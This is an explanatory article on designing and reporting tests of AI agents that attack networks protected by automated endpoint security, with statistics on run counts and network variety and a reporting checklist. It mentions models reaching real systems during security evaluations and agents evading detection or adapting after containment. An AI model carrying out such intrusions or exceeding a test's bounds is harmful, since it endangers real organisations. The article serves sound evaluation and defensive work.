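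Containment that arrives after the theft suggests that the agent was fast, or that the objective was only a few steps away. Adding a pause between the agent's commands helps to distinguish the two, although a slower attack may also look less suspicious. The same agent at the same speed could start to fail if the vendor cuts the response delay from three minutes to 30 seconds.

Success after containment is the best evidence of skill, provided that the agent was responding to the loss. Some agents may try every password they find, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the agent switches accounts at about the same stage in the control arm, where nothing contains it, the switch wasn't a recovery. The transcript also helps, because an agent that adapts will often check whether it has lost the account or the whole machine before choosing its next step. The layout of the range matters too.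 In Prinos and Brush's lab, an attacker could have succeeded just by continuing to use the accounts that Defender left alone.

If the agent succeeds through a machine without the security software, the run mainly shows a gap in the deployment. The evaluator should claim only that the agent found an unprotected machine, because it never had to beat the product there. The evaluator can then install the software on that machine and repeat the attack, and if the agent fails, the organisation knows what to fix. Routes through unprotected machines still belong in a realistic test. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

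### What a failure supports

If the agent succeeds in the control arm but the product repeatedly contains it on a clean range, the evaluator can claim that this product, at these settings, can stop this agent. Many runs that end in containment support only a weaker claim.

If old alerts were still open, the run shows how the product responds on a network already flagged as under attack. That may be relevant to an intruder's second visit, but not to the first. A failure against the strict setting is weak evidence that the agent would fail against customers with looser settings. A noisy first attempt is also weak evidence of inability, because an agent that scans the whole network in its first minute may lose its account before showing what else it can do. The evaluator can let it try again with a new account and its notes from the first attempt. If it then succeeds, the earlier failure came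 from the way the agent started.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a good example of how to report a failure carefully. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the range with a simulated industrial control system. AISI said this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A later version of Mythos completed the range.

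Automatic containment can end an attack before the agent's later skills are tested. If an agent loses its foothold on a receptionist's laptop, the run doesn't show whether it could have attacked a database. To test the later stages, an evaluator can start some runs further into the network, for example on a file server.

Small samples make failures look more reassuring than they are. Suppose an agent's true success rate against a product is 5%. The chance that it fails in all 20 runs of a test is:

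0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So more than a third of such tests would record no success at all. Yet if an attacker used this agent against 50 companies with the same defences, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting into at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A product that stops 95% of attacks is very useful to one company, but that result is much less reassuring to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because many people could use the model against many targets.

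### What human defenders add

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests with real security staff. Its red team, a group that attacks an organisation with permission to find weaknesses, used similar techniques against a government services body and a water utility at the same time. Because the attackers were people, the tests show what defenders can do but not how well AI agents perform against them.

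At the water utility, a program loaded an unexpected file and set off an alert of only medium severity. Staff investigated and isolated the three affected workstations in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). They reinstalled the machines before returning them to users. The red team lost its access and had to continue on an "assume breach" basis, which generally means the organisation gives the testers a foothold. Staff caught the red team again when it tried to cross into the network that runs the utility's industrial equipment.

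The government body's staff also received alerts, but these were rated medium or low and were buried among thousands of false alarms. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how staff looked into alerts about one system, could not work out who owned it or what it did, and closed the case as a false positive. The organisation's several security teams used different endpoint products and could not see each other's alerts. Its analysts had no written escalation procedure, so they tended to wait when unsure.

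Two organisations are too few to measure the value of a good security team, and their networks also differed. The comparison is still a reason not to treat all staffed networks as the same test condition. Chismon, writing for the NCSC, quotes security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. The government body fits that description, because its tools raised alerts but its staff didn't know the systems well enough, or have clear enough procedures, to act on them.

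The red team took full control of the Windows domain in both organisations, even though the utility had good staff. At the utility, the team found a password left in a readable file. An evaluator therefore can't assume that adding staff would make every successful run fail. Staff may instead delay the attacker, limit what it reaches or force it to start again.

A test of automated response leaves out several kinds of human work, but an evaluator can add some of them.

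| What people can do | What the evidence suggests | How to add it to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Connect weak signals | Prinos and Brush cite research that endpoint products split one attack into separate alerts | Give analysts all the records from a run and ask what they would do |
| Question odd behaviour | The government body closed a real alert because nobody could identify the system's owner | Let analysts message a simulated owner, who can deny having logged in |
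| Hunt for intruders without waiting for an alert | CISA trains organisations' staff to do this after its tests | Give a hunter access to the range for a few hours each day |
| Lay traps | Agents in *AgentCyberRange* triggered decoys | Place decoys in half of the runs |
| Rebuild systems | The utility's staff reinstalled machines after isolating them | Reinstall each contained machine during the run |
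| Learn from an attack | The utility's staff removed the red team's first foothold | Let staff change the network before the agent's second attempt |

Of these, prompt investigation has the best support, because the utility's staff acted on a single medium alert that an automated product might have left alone. But prompt investigation takes time that many analysts lack. Tariq and colleagues, cited by Prinos and Brush, estimate that analysts spend more than 25% of their time on false alarms. There is less evidence here about hunting and traps, and none of it measures how often they would stop a current frontier model.

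Range tests also don't measure whether an agent can stay hidden for weeks. CISA runs longer assessments called SILENTSHIELD, in which its red team imitates a foreign state's hackers without warning the organisation's defenders. The team measures how long such intruders could remain on the network, then works with the staff to improve detection and threat hunting. Even a 15-hour run on Zero Energy is too short to measure how long an agent could keep its access. Over a month, somebody may change the stolen password, replace the compromised laptop or install an update that closes the way in. An agent that can copy a database in an hour may be poor at keeping access through such changes.

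Leaving people out of a test can also disadvantage the attacker. CISA's red team got its first access to the government body by sending phishing emails to employees from a trusted internal address. Later it read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack. A range with no staff offers an agent neither opportunity, so the agent's success rate could be lower there than in an office with careless users and inattentive defenders.

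### When nobody is on duty

A small manufacturer may have nobody monitoring security alerts after the last employee leaves at 6 p.m. The security product is then the only active defence until morning, so a test with automated response on and nobody replying to alerts is realistic. If the agent passes that test, and the product, settings and network are similar to the company's, the result is direct evidence that the agent could succeed there overnight.

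A claim about unattended companies should count only the runs that finish while nobody is watching, so the time a run takes is part of the result. If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had started at 6 p.m. on a weekday, about half would still have been under way when staff arrived at 9 a.m. Claims about companies with staff on duty at night also need evidence about how those staff respond.

This kind of test is relevant because attackers already use AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes software that uses language models to automate stages of an intrusion. By November 2026, CISA had responded to many incidents involving such software at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the attackers used the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but worked faster, attacked more organisations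 and tried more varied routes.

That pattern favours testing against vendor automation, because vendors built their detectors for familiar techniques and the main reason to automate a response is to react at machine speed. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the agency is also urging organisations to authorise defensive action in advance. If they do, fewer responses will wait for a manager's approval, and results from tests with automated response will apply to more organisations.

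### One product, one version, one network

Prinos and Brush tested one attack tool against one vendor, in one lab with one network layout. They list this as a limitation and leave open whether their findings apply to CrowdStrike, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks, or to attackers that run on language models.

A result against one vendor's product may well not carry over unchanged to another's. In one lab, Defender's blocking rules covered password theft and remote commands, while its containment responded to other activity, such as spreading between machines and collecting data. Another vendor may divide the work differently or leave containment to rules that the customer writes. An agent that spreads noisily but steals passwords carefully might therefore do badly against one product and well against another, and the ranking of two agents could even reverse.

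A result also applies only to the product version tested. Vendors change their detectors without notice, so a pass from March is only weak evidence about the product in December. Repeating a few runs can show with little effort whether the old result still holds. If the agent succeeded in 18 of 20 runs in March and in none of five in December, something important has changed, although the evaluator still has to rule out a fault in the test range.

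The choice of network can matter even more, and extra runs on the same network don't reduce this uncertainty. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is roughly:

standard error = √(b/k + w/N)

Here b is the variance in the agent's true success rate between networks, k is the number of networks, w is the average variance of a single run within a network, and N is the total number of runs. Suppose the agent's success rate averages 50% across companies' networks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then b is 0.09 and w is 0.16. For 20 runs, the two designs compare as follows:

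- One network with 20 runs: √(0.09/1 + 0.16/20) ≈ 0.31
- Ten networks with two runs each: √(0.09/10 + 0.16/20) ≈ 0.13

Spreading the same number of runs across ten networks reduces the standard error from 31 percentage points to 13. Building ten networks is expensive, but an evaluator can make several versions of one range by moving the database, changing which accounts have access, and closing one route while opening another. These versions resemble each other more than ten real companies would, so the gain will be smaller than in the calculation. They should still help to show whether the agent depends on one lucky feature of the original layout.

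### Whether the agent may rehearse

An evaluator might let an agent practise against the product before the test. This is realistic because real attackers can prepare too, although critics could object that it measures preparation for one opponent instead of general ability. Attackers can buy or rent many of the same products, or practise on a machine they have already taken over. According to IntelFusions, CISA's red team modified an open-source tool for mapping Windows networks so that it would not match the endpoint software's signatures.

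To practise against a security product, an attacker needs a suitable licence. If the product is cloud-connected, it also sends records of the practice attacks to its vendor, which may notice them and improve its detectors before the real attack. A test that gives the agent unlimited private practice could therefore overstate what a criminal group with little money can do, while a test that allows no practice could understate what a well-funded group can do.

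An attacker can usually rehearse against the product but not against the victim's network. An attacker who buys a licence doesn't learn which accounts a company has exempted or where it keeps its customer database. A realistic test would therefore let the agent practise on one network and then attack a different one that runs the same product. If the agent practises on the test network itself, it may memorise the route.

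An evaluator can overstate an agent's success rate by testing several versions of its instructions and reporting only the best score. Suppose the evaluator writes ten versions and tries each in five runs, and every version has a true success rate of 30%. There is an 83% chance that at least one version will succeed in three or more of its five runs. If the evaluator publishes only that version's score, readers will see a success rate of 60% or higher for an agent whose true rate is 30%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best version, making no further changes to it, and scoring it on new runs.

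Letting the agent practice beforehand is reasonable as long as the evaluator discloses it. The results should state how many practice runs the agent had, against which product and network, and what it kept afterwards, such as notes or tools. Running the test with and without practice would show how much it helped. An agent whose score rises from 10% to 60% after a week of practice poses a different problem from one that scores 60% on its first encounter with the product.

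### A checklist for reading a claim

These are the details to look for when someone else reports that an AI agent beat an automated defence, or that the defence beat the agent.

| Detail | What the claim should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The product's name, its version and the test dates | Readers may apply the result to a product that has since changed |
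| Settings | The automation level, rules, exclusions, licence and any unprotected machines | A product that could only log attacks may look like one that failed to stop them |
| Control arm | The success rate with automated response off | The product may get credit for the agent's own mistakes |
| Reset | How the evaluator cleared alerts, blocks and files between runs | One run may decide the next |
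| Human presence | Who could respond, when, and what they could do | Readers may assume that a security team was watching |
| Starting access | The machine, accounts and information the agent began with | A test that started inside the network may sound like a break-in from outside |
| Number of runs | Every run, including faults, and the number of networks | A lucky run may look typical |
| Outcome classes | How many runs ended in each way | Speed, adaptation and gaps in coverage merge into one percentage |
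| Rehearsal | Any practice by the agent and any tuning by the evaluator | Readers may mistake the best of many attempts for ordinary performance |

A missing detail usually narrows a claim without making it worthless. If a test had no control arm, for example, readers can still accept that the agent reached its objective. Whether human defenders took part matters most when the agent succeeds, because a security team might have stopped an agent that got past automation alone. If the agent fails against automation alone, adding competent defenders would probably not have helped it, unless it could have deceived them.

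### Correcting an overstated claim

Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) is a Polish news story about Zero Energy. The headline means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts built it over months." Its summary correctly describes a test in a practice environment, but someone who reads only the headline could think the British government was attacked.

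The "British security" in the headline was the practice network of a fictional company, which did take AISI five months to prepare. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, not the public service that "ChatGPT" suggests, and states that the results don't reflect how the model performs with them on. Thesis9 likewise cautions that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. "Five hours" was the fastest of 12 runs, about a third of the median time. The headline also omits the strongest result, that the model succeeded in every run.

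A more accurate headline is hardly any longer: "AI model breaks into hardened test network in all 12 attempts, with no defenders on duty." The article itself has room for the other conditions:

GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the research administrator's scrambled password in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours. Its cyber safeguards were off, and it had a connection to the network from the start. Automated endpoint protection was on, but nobody was responding to alerts, and a router error made part of the attack easier.
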